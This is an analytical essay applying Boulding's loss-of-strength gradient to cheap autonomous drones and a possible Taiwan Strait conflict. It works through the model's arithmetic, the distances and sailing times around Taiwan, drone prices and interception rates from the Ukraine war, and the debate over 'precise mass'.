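# Autonomous drones and the cost of projecting military power over distance, with the Taiwan Strait as the test case

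## What is the loss-of-strength gradient?

The loss-of-strength gradient is the rate at which a state's usable military strength falls with distance from its home base. The economist Kenneth Boulding introduced the idea in 1962 in *Conflict and Defense*, and scholars of war have since used it to explain why a country can dominate its neighbours and still fail against a much weaker opponent on another continent. Moving soldiers, shells and fuel takes time and money, ties up ships and aircraft, and exposes them to attack, so a state can use only part of its strength far from home.

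Cheap autonomous drones, meaning uncrewed aircraft and boats that can do some of their work without a link to a human operator, could make the gradient flatter or steeper. If they let a state hit hard far from home at little extra cost, its strength falls more slowly with distance, and distance offers less protection. The gradient steepens if drones turn troopships and supply convoys into easy targets, because forces far from home become harder to move and supply.

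The Taiwan Strait, the hardest test of the question, separates mainland China from Taiwan, a self-governing island that China claims. To take the island by force, China would have to carry an army across the strait, and the United States, Taiwan's main backer, would have to bring forces across the Pacific to stop it. Taiwan also makes many of the advanced chips that train and run artificial intelligence, so a war there would have effects well beyond China and Taiwan.

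### Boulding's model

Boulding summarized the idea as "the further, the weaker", a phrase that Pickering (2012) cites in *Proximity, maps and conflict*, a study of distance and war. Boulding's diagram plots strength against distance, with state A at the left end and state B at the right. Each state is strongest at home, and its strength falls along a line that slopes down towards the other state. A is stronger to the left of the point where the lines cross, and B is stronger to the right. Boulding called the area in which a state is stronger its sphere of influence.

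If the lines are straight, the arithmetic is short. Let S0 be a state's strength at home, d the distance from home, and k the strength it loses with each unit of distance:

`S(d) = S0 − k × d`

Here k is the loss-of-strength gradient, and a bigger k means a steeper fall. Now put two states a distance D apart, with home strengths SA and SB and slopes a and b. At a point d units from A, A can apply SA − a × d. B has to cover the remaining D − d units and can apply SB − b × (D − d). The two are equal at

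`d* = (SA − SB + b × D) / (a + b)`

Suppose A has a home strength of 100, B has 60, and they are 10 units apart. If both lose 5 per unit of distance from home, their strengths are equal 9 units from A. A reaches B's home with 50 against B's 60, so it cannot overpower B. If both slopes are halved to 2.5, A arrives with 75, which is enough. If they are doubled to 10, A arrives with nothing. The first three rows below give these cases, and the last two change the slope for one side only.

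| A's slope | B's slope | Where the lines cross (distance from A) | A's strength at B's home | B's strength at A's home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 9 | 50 | 10 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | nowhere between them | 75 | 35 |
| 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 5.2 | 0 | 35 |
| 2.5 | 10 | nowhere between them | 75 | 0 |

Flattening the gradient for everyone favours the stronger state. When both sides share one slope k, the formula becomes D/2 + (SA − SB)/(2k): the midpoint, plus a bonus for the stronger side that grows as k shrinks. Very steep slopes push the frontier back towards the middle and leave each state safe in its own half, whatever their totals. (Above a slope of 16, in this example, the two lines reach zero before they meet, and a strip of ground opens up where neither state can apply any strength.)

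The last two rows show that whether A can overpower B at home depends on A's slope, not B's. A needs SA − a × D to exceed SB, which here means a slope below 4. A weak state that wants to survive therefore gains nothing, on this measure, from improving its own reach. It has to raise its strength at home or make the attacker lose more strength on the way. Terrain alone can make the two sides' slopes differ. Pickering quotes the Dutch scholar Johan de Vree, who held that the distance from one state to another may be greater than the distance back, because whoever occupies a good position can reach attackers more easily than they can reach him.

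Boulding called a state unconditionally viable if no rival can overpower it on its own ground. In the second row, B is not unconditionally viable. Buhaug (2010), in *Dude, Where's My Conflict?*, infers that a defender who faces more projected power than it has at home should give in without a fight, and that battles should happen where the two sides' projected powers are about equal. Buhaug applied this logic to civil wars by testing whether they break out further from the capital in countries with more powerful governments, since a strong government should be able to project power further before rebels can match it.

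In *War Without Pain, and Other Models*, a review of Boulding's book, Schelling (1963), a founder of deterrence theory, objected that the model leaves out uncertainty. Nobody in it gambles, misjudges or strikes early for fear of being struck, so it cannot deal with Germany's bet on a quick victory over France in 1914. Schelling also recalled Clausewitz's warning that the enemy will throw back an overextended army that loses momentum deep in its territory, so the army does not simply stop where the two sides' strengths are equal. He thought a model with only two countries could probably not account for how the Americans won their independence from Britain, because a third country can deter the stronger side. In 1962 Boulding himself thought a numerical measure of strength difficult but possible, but by 1989, as Pickering notes, he thought it "virtually impossible".

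Given those objections, the model is most useful for showing which side a change helps or hurts. The 100 and the 60 don't measure troops or dollars, and nobody can read the slope between China and Taiwan off a chart.

Boulding's straight lines leave out the fixed cost of entering a conflict. A more recent paper, *The Supply Side Determinants of Territory and Conflict*, derives the geography of conflict from economies of scale in producing violence and the cost of projecting it over distance. In an experiment that varied the fixed cost of entry, players were more likely to end up with exclusive territories when that cost was higher. This suggests that cheap weapons, by lowering the cost of entry, would leave more ground contested. That is an inference from a laboratory game, but it fits poorly with the picture of a single point where two sides' strength lines cross.

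### Forward bases

A state that cannot reduce the strength it loses per unit of distance can base forces closer to its target. In the example, A's strength of 100 at home falls to 50 by the time it reaches B. A force of only 75 at a base eight units out has two units left to travel, so it loses 10 and arrives with 65, enough to overpower B. A would need a strength of 115 at home to deliver the same 65.

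That was Boulding's practical point during the Cold War. *Risk Distance* (Demarest, Welch and Bartles, 2016) treats the diagram as a simplified picture of the American and Soviet blocs, from which Boulding concluded, with many disclaimers, that placing forces in Europe was a more sensible way to improve the American position than adding to total American power. It also claims that, in his scheme, the Soviet side could move the point of equal strength towards the United States even if the United States had added more to its total. With fixed slopes this is impossible, because the point moves by the difference between the two additions, divided by a + b. It can happen only if the slopes also change or if one side puts its new forces nearer the front, so where a state adds strength can matter more than how much it adds.

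Pickering points out that in the Korean War, for example, American troops already in Japan began moving to Korea the day after President Truman committed ground forces.

Bases need guarding, and they need ships to resupply them. They also lie closer to the enemy, whose missiles and drones may reach them, a serious problem for the American bases nearest Taiwan. Demarest and colleagues distinguish three kinds of distance: map distance; cost distance, which is the time, money and other resources needed to move people and things; and risk distance, the point beyond which going on would be imprudent or self-destructive. As cost distance rises, risk distance usually shrinks. A base shortens the cost distance, but if the enemy can hit it, the added risk offsets part of that gain.

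### From kilometres to days

Strength falls because of the time and cost of covering a distance, rather than the kilometres themselves. In *The War Trap* (1981), the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita discounted a state's power by the time it takes to travel from the seat of that power to the fighting. Schelling had already noted in a 1963 footnote that if distance is measured in units of transport cost, the gradient becomes part of the distance instead of a separate quantity.

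Technology can lower the gradient by making travel faster. If a force loses c units of strength per day of travel and covers v kilometres a day, it loses c/v units per kilometre, so doubling its speed halves the gradient. In the worked example, this is the change from a slope of 5 to 2.5. With faster transport on both sides, B can no longer hold out at home, even though neither army has grown.

Pickering tested something close to this idea by measuring the distance from the attacker's capital to the victim's nearest edge. Each additional 1,000 km was associated with about 36 per cent lower odds of conflict. Measuring instead from the attacker's nearest edge to the victim's capital gave the same coefficient. The results therefore link distance to peace, but they cannot separate the attacker's difficulties from the defender's.

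### Did earlier technology flatten the gradient?

Boulding came to think that proximity mattered less than it had. In *The Meaning of the Twentieth Century* (1964), he described a military revolution in which moving armed forces had become much cheaper and there had been "an enormous increase in the range of the deadly projectile". Aircraft and missiles could now do from far away what armies had once had to march to do. By 2004, this had become an argument about policy. In a speech to veterans that August, President George W. Bush also took the view that proximity mattered less, and others used the claim to support bringing American forces home from foreign bases.

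Kieran Webb replied in 2007 that distance still matters, for two reasons. War is competitive, so a gain in mobility does not stay with one side. Great powers also decline, so a country that can pay to overcome distance today may not be able to later. Webb examined the Boer War, the Falklands war of 1982 and the Gulf War of 1991. In the Gulf War, ships carried 94.4 per cent of all cargo delivered and aircraft carried the rest. Much of the sea total was fuel moved within the region, but 84.9 per cent of the dry cargo sent into the theatre also went by sea. The United States had the richest air force in the world, months to prepare and friendly ports to unload in. Aircraft shortened the journey for people and urgent parts, but most of what the army needed still travelled at the speed of a ship.

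Webb's evidence is about what it takes to sustain a war, while Markowitz and Fariss (2013), in *Going the Distance*, studied what determines how far states send their forces in the first place. They argued that states should project power more often and over longer distances when doing so costs less and when they have more wealth to pay for it. They tested this with a time series of the whole international system from 1870 to 1936 and with data on every militarised dispute between states from 1870 to 2000. They found that both the distance and the frequency of power projection depended on its cost.

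Markowitz and Fariss provide the best evidence that technology has moved the gradient. In Boulding's terms, a state's maximum reach is S0/k, its home strength divided by the rate at which that strength declines with distance. Growing richer raises S0 and cheaper transport lowers k, and either change extends the state's reach. Markowitz and Fariss distinguish these two effects in their argument, but the outcome they measure is where states sent forces. A state can send a warship to a distant quarrel without being able to win there, so their data are better evidence of the cost of sending forces than of the strength those forces have on arrival.

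Money alone is not enough either. Markowitz and Fariss (2018), in *Power, proximity, and democracy*, note that only some powerful states build the means to project power, and propose that they do so when they face a competitive geopolitical environment. Those that do must keep paying for it. In the first months of the pandemic, the defence analyst Mazarr (2020) argued that the military demands of competing with China, Russia and others were already becoming financially untenable for the United States, and that it should rethink commitments including long-distance power projection. That argument gets stronger if drones make the far end of the journey more dangerous.

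Statistics on war do not support the idea that distance has stopped mattering. Pickering mapped every state for each year from 1946 to 2010 and measured the distance between each pair in ten ways. In more than 550,000 yearly observations of pairs of states up to 2001, of which 294 were years of war, greater distance was associated with lower odds of war on every measure tested. The odds fell by about 27 per cent for each extra 1,000 km between the nearest points of two states. The size of the effect depends heavily on the measure, though. By average distance, states about 1,400 km apart were almost 33 times as likely to be in a dispute as states about 15,900 km apart. With the mixture of measures that earlier researchers had used, close states were only a little over four times as likely to be in a dispute as distant ones.

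Neighbours fight more partly because they can reach each other, as Boulding argued, and partly because they have more to fight about, such as a border, a river, or a minority left on the other side of the border. Pickering's comparisons do not separate reach from motive, and no regression of war on distance alone could, so they do not show how much of the pattern is due to the loss-of-strength gradient.

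The loss-of-strength gradient may help settle an old debate in international relations about when war is more likely. One view is that war is more likely at parity, when two states are about equally strong and each thinks it can win. The other is that it is more likely under preponderance, when one state is much stronger and tempted to use its advantage. Hegre (2008), in *Gravitating toward War*, argued that larger and more powerful countries have both greater ability and stronger incentives to get into armed conflicts. The article's subtitle, "Preponderance May Pacify, but Power Kills", partly supports both views. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, attributes the continuing debate partly to scholars overlooking the gradient when they compare two states' power.

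In the worked example, A has a strength of 100 and B has 60, so a researcher who compares only these totals and ignores the slope would classify the pair as a case of preponderance. But if the slope is 4, A has 60 left when it reaches B's home, where they would fight, and the two are equal. If the slope is 8, A arrives with only 20, and B is three times as strong. A change in military technology that alters the slope can therefore move two states from one category to another even if their armies and economies stay the same.

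### Strike, carry, hold and supply

Boulding drew one line for each state, but strength declines with distance at different rates for different military tasks. Most of the confusion about whether technology flattens the gradient comes from using that one line for several tasks.

The gradient for strikes, meaning attacks on distant targets, has flattened the most since 1962, because the weapon makes the trip alone and does not have to come back. But Boulding saw that the longer a projectile's range, the harder it is to aim well and to know whether it has hit. Schelling was less impressed by "sheer mileage" and answered with an example from before the missile age. During the battle of the Marne in 1914, German headquarters had almost entirely lost touch with its own units, and a lieutenant colonel sent to the front with full powers gave the order to retreat. Cheap one-way attack drones, which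 fly to a target and explode there, reduce the cost of range again, but they still have to find the right target.

Carrying means moving troops and their equipment to the fighting. It is measured by lift, the number of troops and tonnes of cargo that ships and aircraft can move in one trip or one day. A missile that crosses an ocean does not add to its own side's lift, but it may well reduce the other side's by sinking ships.

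After landing, a force must hold the ground, which means controlling it from day to day and denying it to the enemy. Bombing alone does not capture an island. The force needs fuel, ammunition, food and spare parts every day for as long as it stays. A state carries each unit across once but must keep supplying it, so if its ability to deliver supplies falls steeply with distance, a successful landing can still fail some weeks later.

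Boulding's two causes of flattening affect different tasks. Cheaper transport helps a state carry and supply its forces, while longer-range projectiles help it strike. By the 1991 Gulf War, aircraft could hit targets anywhere in Iraq, but the army that had to retake Kuwait still depended on ships. The slopes for these tasks also affect one another. When one side's strike slope flattens, its opponent's carry and supply slopes steepen, because ships and trucks that used to be out of range now come under fire. One invention can therefore flatten the gradient for a state that only wants to strike targets and steepen it for a state that wants to land troops and keep them there. A claim that drones flatten or steepen the gradient means little unless it specifies the task and the side.

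### The distances around Taiwan

The Taiwan Strait is roughly 170 km wide. American forces start from much further away, and their nearest large base is on Okinawa, a Japanese island north-east of Taiwan. The table gives straight-line distances to Taipei, which are shorter than real routes, and the time a ship would need to cover them at a steady 20 knots.

| Starting point | Distance (km) | Compared with the width of the strait | Sailing time at 20 knots |
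|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese coast, across the strait | 170 | 1 | under 5 hours |
| Okinawa | 640 | 4 times | 17 hours |
| Guam | 2,750 | 16 times | 3 days |
| Hawaii | 8,100 | 48 times | 9 days |
| San Diego, California | 11,100 | 65 times | 12 to 13 days |

Suppose a force needs 5,000 tonnes of supplies a day, and each ship carries 10,000 tonnes. If loading and unloading took no time, supplying the force from San Diego would take about 12 ships in constant rotation. From Guam it would take about three, and from the Chinese coast a single ship would be idle most of the day. These numbers are illustrative, but the proportions hold for any load. A longer route needs more ships to deliver the same tonnage, and each ship spends more days at sea, where an enemy can find it.

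Boulding's two-country line does not quite fit the Taiwan Strait, which involves three parties. Taiwan would fight at home and lose no strength to distance. China's forces would travel a short way and US forces a very long way, unless they were already nearby. If China and the United States lost the same amount of strength per kilometre, the United States would have to make up for 10,930 km more distance than China from San Diego, 2,580 km more from Guam and 470 km more from Okinawa. These shorter distances are the reason to keep forces in Guam and Okinawa.

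In Schelling's third-country case, a state that could not hold out alone may still be safe as long as another power deters its attacker. Taiwan is in that position to the extent that it could not beat off China by itself. The effect of a change in the gradient therefore depends on which pair of states one considers. If carrying and supplying an army became easier for everybody, China would land on Taiwan with more of its strength intact. That would be bad for Taiwan, but the United States, with up to 65 times as far to go, would recover far more strength than China, which would be good for Taiwan if the Americans came. If the same jobs became harder for everybody, Taiwan would be safer from a landing, but the help it counts on would have more trouble arriving.

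## What does reach cost when the weapon is a drone?

Cheap drones should flatten the strike gradient further, because a longer trip adds little cost beyond fuel. How much they do so depends on the type of drone and how many the defender stops along the way. The word "drone" covers machines whose prices differ by a factor of about 100,000. Horowitz and Kahn (2026), in *First Ukraine, Now Iran*, argue that using one name for all of them makes it harder to judge what each does in battle.

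### From a few hundred dollars to $30 million

FPV ("first-person view") drones are the cheapest. A pilot steers these small craft, which usually have four rotors, through an onboard camera. StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* puts recent battlefield designs at a few hundred dollars each. The Hoover Institution's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* gives the racing type a range of 2 km, but front-line pilots now fly them much further. Loitering munitions, which circle over an area until an operator finds a target, have a longer range. Russia's Lancet can fly about 40 km.

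One-way attack drones fly much farther. The best known is Iran's Shahed-136, which Russia builds as the Geran-2. Horowitz and Kahn give it a range of up to 2,000 km and a price of $20,000 to $50,000. In 2026 Russia added faster, jet-powered models. One of these, the Geran-5, has a range of 950 to 1,000 km and a warhead of about 90 kg, according to Sizov's Ukrainian article *«Герань-5»* (2026). Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no 'antidote' to Russia's new jet-powered drones* (2026) cites estimates that the jet models cost several times as much as their predecessors.

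Large reusable drones such as the American Reaper can fly for 27 hours, fire guided weapons and return. The Hoover Institution puts the price of a Reaper at about $30 million, half that of a fighter jet. The cruise missile in the table is Russia's Kh-22, taken from *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

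| Class | Example | Range | Payload | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPV drone | racing-type quadcopter | 2 km and up | light weapons | a few hundred dollars |
| Medium-range loitering munition | Lancet | 40 km | small warhead | no reliable figure |
| One-way attack drone, propeller | Shahed-136 / Geran-2 | up to 2,000 km | 40 to 100 kg | $20,000 to $50,000 |
| One-way attack drone, jet | Geran-5 | 950 to 1,000 km | about 90 kg | several times a Geran-2 |
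| Large reusable drone | MQ-9 Reaper | over 1,000 km | guided weapons | about $30 million |
| Cruise missile | Kh-22 | several hundred km from the bomber | about 1,000 kg | about $1 million |
| Crewed aircraft | fighter jet | several hundred km and back | several tonnes | about $60 million |

An FPV drone launched from the Chinese coast would fall into the sea long before it reached Taiwan, unless something larger carried it most of the way. This is possible, since a Geran flew over Ukraine with two FPV drones on its back in March 2026, according to CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*. A Geran-2 could cross the 170 km strait in about an hour, and its range covers Okinawa but not Guam.

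Sea drones (boats without a crew) and undersea drones do not fit the table well. They range in size from small boats packed with explosive to craft resembling small submarines, and they face guns, barriers and patrol craft instead of an air-defence network. The Hoover Institution also treats them separately, saying that trends among flying drones don't apply to them.

### Why range costs money

Small drones usually run on batteries, which are quiet, simple to maintain and easy to recharge near the front. Fuel gives more range and a heavier payload, but it needs an engine and tanks, and a larger airframe to lift them. Navigation also costs more over long distances. A pilot two kilometres away can find a trench on a screen, whereas a drone crossing a country needs satellite navigation, protection against jamming and a backup for when the signal fails. Steering it at that distance also requires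 a way to relay the control signal beyond the horizon. For this reason, the Hoover Institution expects a war with China to require larger and more expensive drones than those in Ukraine.

The biggest jump in price comes from building a drone to return. A Reaper costs more than 800 times as much as a $35,000 Shahed, and much of the difference pays for sensors, weapons and an airframe fit to fly hundreds of missions. The extra money buys little against a capable opponent. In a 2023 review of NATO's drones, the think tank CEPA counted at least two American Reapers and an Italian one lost over Libya between 2019 and 2022, and at least 18 Turkish-made TB2 drones lost by Ukraine. In 2013 the general who ran the US Air Force's combat command called such drones "useless in a contested environment".

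A drone's price depends on where it is made as well as its range. *Russian Drone Warfare Destruction Development Defence and Deterrence* (2025) cites reports that Russia paid $200,000 for each imported Shahed and about $35,000 for each one made in its own factories, though the design and range were nearly the same. The $35,000 figure is a careful guess by CSIS, which took the midpoint between the lowest estimate, $20,000, and the often-quoted $50,000. CSIS also noted that a British analyst who had examined a captured drone's components put the figure nearer $80,000.

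### Cost per arrival

A cheap weapon that rarely arrives may be an expensive way to hit something. The figure that matters to the attacker is the cost per arrival:

`cost per arrival = unit price / share that gets through`

CSIS calculated the cost per target struck from Ukrainian air force reports covering September 2022 to December 2024, when Russia launched more than 14,700 one-way attack drones. About 90 per cent failed to reach their targets, so each hit took about ten drones, which cost $350,000 at $35,000 apiece. The Kh-22 missile got through 94.6 per cent of the time and cost around $1 million per target struck, the lowest cost for any missile suited to long-range strikes. A drone hit therefore cost roughly a third as much.

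| Share the defender stops | Drones launched per arrival | Cost per arrival at $35,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3.3 | $117,000 |
| 80% | 5 | $175,000 |
| 90% | 10 | $350,000 |
| 95% | 20 | $700,000 |
| 97% | 33 | $1.17 million |

The cost of an arrival rises faster as the interception rate gets higher. Going from 70 to 80 per cent adds $58,000, while going from 90 to 95 per cent adds $350,000. At about 96.5 per cent the drone loses its cost advantage over the Kh-22. For the same reason, if an official rate of 95 per cent is off by two points in either direction, the actual cost could be anywhere from $500,000 to $1.17 million.

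Warhead size also affects the comparison. A Shahed carries 50 kg of explosive and, if nine in ten fail, delivers it at about $7,000 per kilogram. A Kh-22 delivers a tonne at about $1,000 per kilogram. The Shahed's 50 kg is enough for a transformer or a parked aircraft, but the missile is better value against a bridge or a bunker.

Russia launches cheap imitations among its real drones, and CSIS could not tell them apart in the data. Two official counts for October 2026 indicate how many there are. The Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026) lists 4,859 Shahed-type drones destroyed, including jets. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) lists 2,688 jets and a combined 4,455 propeller Shaheds, cheaper look-alikes and decoys. Subtracting the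 first count from the sum of these two figures leaves about 2,300 look-alikes and decoys, or about half of the 4,455. If the older data held a similar share, Russia was paying a good deal less than $350,000 for each real hit.

### The defence caught up, then the jets came

By early 2026 Ukraine was using small, cheap electric interceptor drones, directed by a network of radars, cameras and microphones, to ram Russia's propeller drones. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that interceptor sorties rose by nearly 55 per cent from February to March, that interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones by May, and that Russian launches then fell noticeably. It also reports that Russia sent about 350 jet drones in June and about 1,500 in July, and that the gap between launches and interceptions widened again.

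The first jet model flew at 300 to 350 km/h, about twice the speed of a Geran-2. *Russia's Jet-Powered Shahed Drones Are Quickly Evolving* (Altman, 2026) reports that the newer Geran-4 uses speed and altitude to get past low-cost interceptors. In September Ukraine stopped only about 55 per cent of 2,730 jet drones, according to President Zelensky, quoted in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Fenbert, 2026). On 6 December Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said Ukraine was stopping 80 per cent of jet drones and 95 to 100 per cent of ordinary Shaheds, depending on the weather.

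The table compares jet and propeller drones at three dates, using 95 per cent for the propeller drones in December. The middle row comes from *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026). The first figure in that row covers all drones other than jets, so it may include decoys. The last column gives the price at which a jet drone would cost Russia as much per arrival as a $35,000 propeller drone.

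| Ukrainian figures, 2026 | Propeller drones stopped | Jets stopped | Cost per propeller arrival | Break-even price of a jet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October | 89% | 66% | $318,000 | $108,000 |
| 22–28 November | 91% | 77% | $389,000 | $89,000 |
| 6 December | 95% | 80% | $700,000 | $140,000 |

These break-even prices are about two and a half to four times the price of a Geran-2. Meduza's "several times as much" is roughly in line with that, so jets probably saved Russia little or no money per hit. They did give it more hits. In the last full week of November, 255 jets and roughly 70 other drones escaped interception. Over the whole month, according to the independent analyst Owl Insight (2026) in *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia*, Ukraine downed 82 per cent of 6,421 drones, which leaves more than 1,100 that it did not down.

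All these rates come from one side of the war, and a drone that wasn't shot down did not necessarily hit anything. The trend is easier to trust than any single number. To keep getting drones past air defenses, Russia had to pay several times more per drone and give up about half the range, since a Geran-5 flies at most 1,000 km, compared with 2,000 km for a Geran-2.

That trade affects the gradient. Boulding's line falls by a fixed amount per kilometre, but defences along a route stop a fixed share of the drones still flying. Suppose, for illustration, that every 100 km of defended ground stops a fifth of the remaining drones. Out of 100 launched, 80 survive the first 100 km, 33 survive 500 km and 11 survive 1,000 km. The cost per arrival rises from $44,000 to $107,000 to $326,000, though every drone had the same price. Over open water with no ships about, distance would add almost nothing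 to the cost per arrival. Cheap drones therefore flatten the strike gradient where nobody is shooting at them, and elsewhere its slope depends mostly on the defender.

### What the defender pays

The cost-exchange ratio is what the attacker spends divided by what the defender spends to stop it, or loses to it. Horowitz and Kahn give about $4 million for a Patriot interceptor and $125,000 for a Coyote, a small and comparatively cheap one. CSIS puts a missile for NASAMS, a medium-range system, at slightly over $1 million. Against a $35,000 drone, and assuming one shot per kill, the ratios come out like this:

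| Interceptor | Price | Attacker's dollars per defender's dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot | $4 million | 0.009 |
| NASAMS | $1 million | 0.035 |
| Coyote | $125,000 | 0.28 |

A ratio below 1 favours the attacker, and all three are far below that. But as CEPA argued, the comparison should include the value of the target and the harm avoided, not just the drone's price. An air-defence radar costs far more than one Patriot missile, and in March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, a single drone killed six American service members. Each decision to fire an expensive missile at a drone can therefore be sensible, even if doing so repeatedly is ruinously expensive.

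Defenders run out of interceptors before they run out of money. By 2 March the United Arab Emirates had reported 689 drones and 174 ballistic missiles aimed at it, while Lockheed Martin built only about 600 Patriot interceptors in all of 2025. Horowitz and Kahn worried that the United States would draw on missiles it needs to deter China.

Interceptor drones change this calculation. Militarnyi's *Over the Past Month, 1,200 Shaheds Were Shot Down Over Ukraine* (November 2026) reported that one manufacturer's interceptors had brought down 1,200 Shaheds in a month. At $35,000 each, those Shaheds cost about $42 million. Shooting them down with Patriots would have cost $4.8 billion and used up two years of production at the 2025 rate. The defender spends less than the attacker when an interceptor's price, divided by its chance of a hit, is less than the price of its target. At a hit rate of one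 in two, an interceptor could cost up to $17,500 and still break even against a Geran-2. The defender must also pay for the detection network and for crews to wait every night wherever a drone might come.

Jet drones have made Ukraine rely more on expensive weapons again. Drapatyi said that F-16 fighters shoot down 40 per cent of them and that air-to-air missiles are in short supply. For October, that share comes to more than 1,000 drones. If only a quarter of those kills took one missile each, Ukraine would have used about 270. At the rate CSIS gives, that is twice the monthly American output of the AIM-9X, a common air-to-air missile. Western suppliers have a worse problem with ballistic missiles, of which Ukraine stopped 8 per cent between September and November, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026).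 Drones that use up interceptors also help those missiles get through.

### What autonomy adds

"Autonomous" covers several different abilities, the most ordinary of which is navigating without satellite signals. The original Shahed followed a pre-set route by satellite navigation, and when the signal failed, an inertial unit estimated the drone's position from its movements. Jamming or faking the signal is one of the cheapest defences. A Ukrainian air force official claimed in early 2026 that it stopped nearly half the Gerans in some night attacks, and CSIS describes a race in which Russia kept improving the drones' resistance to it. Inertial backup is routine in late 2026, but its errors build up with time, so a drone that is a little off course after 100 km may be well off after 1,000.

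Holding a target is a separate ability. A person picks the target, and software keeps the drone on it through the last stretch, when jamming is usually worst. This is also routine, at least against targets in the air. Ukraine's interceptor drones steer themselves in the final stage, and according to Meduza, the operator only has to launch one towards the incoming drone, which takes much less skill.

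Drones do not routinely choose targets without human involvement. The clearest case is Russia's V2U. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Russia has "likely" used it in combat as a fully autonomous weapon, and its developers have kept working on it despite civilian casualties. The evidence is indirect but fairly strong. Captured V2Us had no equipment for operator control but had enough computing power to recognise objects, and they appeared to pick targets independently.

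Long-range drones, by contrast, have moved towards more human control. By early 2026, according to CSIS, Gerans of every series carried radios that passed signals from one drone to the next, so an operator in Russia could watch live video and redirect a drone in flight. Luftlage argues in *Networking the Shahed* that these links let the Geran-2 attack more than the pre-programmed targets it was built for. The relay chain works only if enough drones are in the air at once, and some have to circle to pass on signals.

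Distance makes that chain harder to maintain. The curve of the Earth limits a direct link from a ground station to about 40 km for a drone flying at 100 m, and to about 225 km at 3,000 m. Beyond that, the attacker needs relays or satellites, which the defender can try to jam or shoot down. The target also has more time to move. A Geran-2 would take about an hour to cross the Taiwan Strait, during which a ship at 20 knots could travel 37 km. The drone would take about four hours to fly the 640 km between Taipei and Okinawa, and the ship could travel about 150 km in that time.

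A drone can hit a port, an airfield or a fuel depot by navigation alone, at any range its fuel allows, because the target doesn't move. To hit a ship far out at sea, it needs either a working link the whole way or the ability to find and recognise the ship on its own, which is the least proven of the three abilities. The strike gradient is therefore flatter for attacks on bases than for attacks on ships under way.

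### Precise mass and its critics

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, calls the new use of cheap, accurate and increasingly autonomous weapons in very large numbers "precise mass." He and Kahn argue that it lets weaker states strike at long range and wear down richer ones, and that it will become a regular feature of war, as machine guns and tanks did. They base this on prices, production rates and the record of use in Ukraine and the Gulf. Russia said it was aiming for up to 1,000 Geran-2s a day in 2026, while Lockheed Martin hopes to raise its output of the most advanced American anti-ship missile to about 500 a year. The United States copied the Shahed and fielded its version, LUCAS, after 18 months in the Pentagon's procurement system.

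In *Will the Drone Always Get Through?* (2022), Calcara, Gilli and colleagues tested an assumption that most of the literature had made without testing, that drones favour the attacker. They checked the usual claims about avoiding or saturating air defences against radar engineering, signal processing and air defence practice. They found that small size shortens detection range only a little. Radars tend to filter out slow objects, but operators can change the filter. Flying low helps less when the radar is on a mast, a hill or an aircraft. They concluded that the drones of the time would not systematically get through modern, connected air defences. They made no firm prediction for the next generation, but noted that air defences would improve too.

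The two sides are partly talking about different weapons. Calcara and colleagues studied only armed drones with a take-off weight above 600 kg, the Reaper's class, and left out the smallest drones because of their short range and light payload. A propeller-driven Shahed weighs much less than 600 kg but flies 2,000 km, so it falls between those two groups. Losses over Libya and Ukraine suggest that their conclusions about the Reaper's class have held up well.

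They have also held up better on the Shahed than one might expect. A defence that stops 95 per cent of propeller drones can plainly detect them and hit them easily. Their warning not to assume that defences stand still fits the spring of 2026, when interceptor drones pushed the cost of each drone that got through towards that of a missile. But Horowitz's argument is mainly about whether a defence can keep hitting drones, not whether it can hit them at all. It holds even if most drones are shot down, as long as the defender runs short of something first.

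*Drones and the Changing Character of War*, from the US Army War College's press, faults Horowitz's earlier writing for not explaining how these weapons change the role of mass on the battlefield. A Hoover Institution essay argues that low cost matters only if a state can also deliver, replace and adapt its weapons quickly. Russia's jet drones are a good example. Launches rose from about 350 in June to 2,730 in September, and Ukraine needed until December to raise its interception rate from 55 to 80 per cent. Russia had the advantage during those months, though at a higher price per drone.

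Calcara and colleagues' finding applies to countries with dense, modern defences. Ukraine built a cheap version of these defences over four years of nightly attacks. CSIS judged that the United States was struggling to field an equally affordable mix of defences, and the Hoover Institution found that neither the American nor the Taiwanese military had integrated drones as deeply as Ukraine had before the 2022 invasion.

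## What has the war in Ukraine shown about drones and distance?

In the war in Ukraine, drones have made it cheaper to hit distant targets but more expensive to move a truck over the last 20 kilometres to the front. Russia and Ukraine have each used drones long enough, and in large enough numbers, that their effects on striking, carrying, supplying and holding ground can be examined separately.

### Russia's long-range campaign

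Russia launched its first Shaheds in September 2022, fewer than ten that month. CSIS's *The Geography of Coercion* counts about 250 the next month and 5,000 to 6,000 a month in the second half of 2025. In 2025 as a whole, Russia launched about 55,000 one-way attack drones and just under 2,000 missiles. Monthly launches have grown more slowly since. According to Owl Insight, Russia launched 6,421 drones in November 2026, including 707 on the busiest night, and about 44 per cent of the month's total were jet-powered.

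Ukraine does not publish how many drones it launches at Russia. The only running count comes from the Russian defence ministry, which lists the drones it claims to have shot down. *В ноябре над Россией сбили 15,8 тыс. дронов* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, adds up those reports to more than 122,000 drones so far in 2026. The claimed number rose from 118 a day at the start of the year to more than 500 a day in November. Owl Insight considers the ministry's data heavily manipulated, so the growth is more believable than the totals.

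| Month | Drones Russia launched | Ukrainian drones Russia claims to have shot down |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | about 250 | no figure |
| October 2025 | about 5,500 | no figure |
| Early 2026 | more than 5,000 a month | about 3,600 a month |
| October 2026 | 5,984 | 19,105 |
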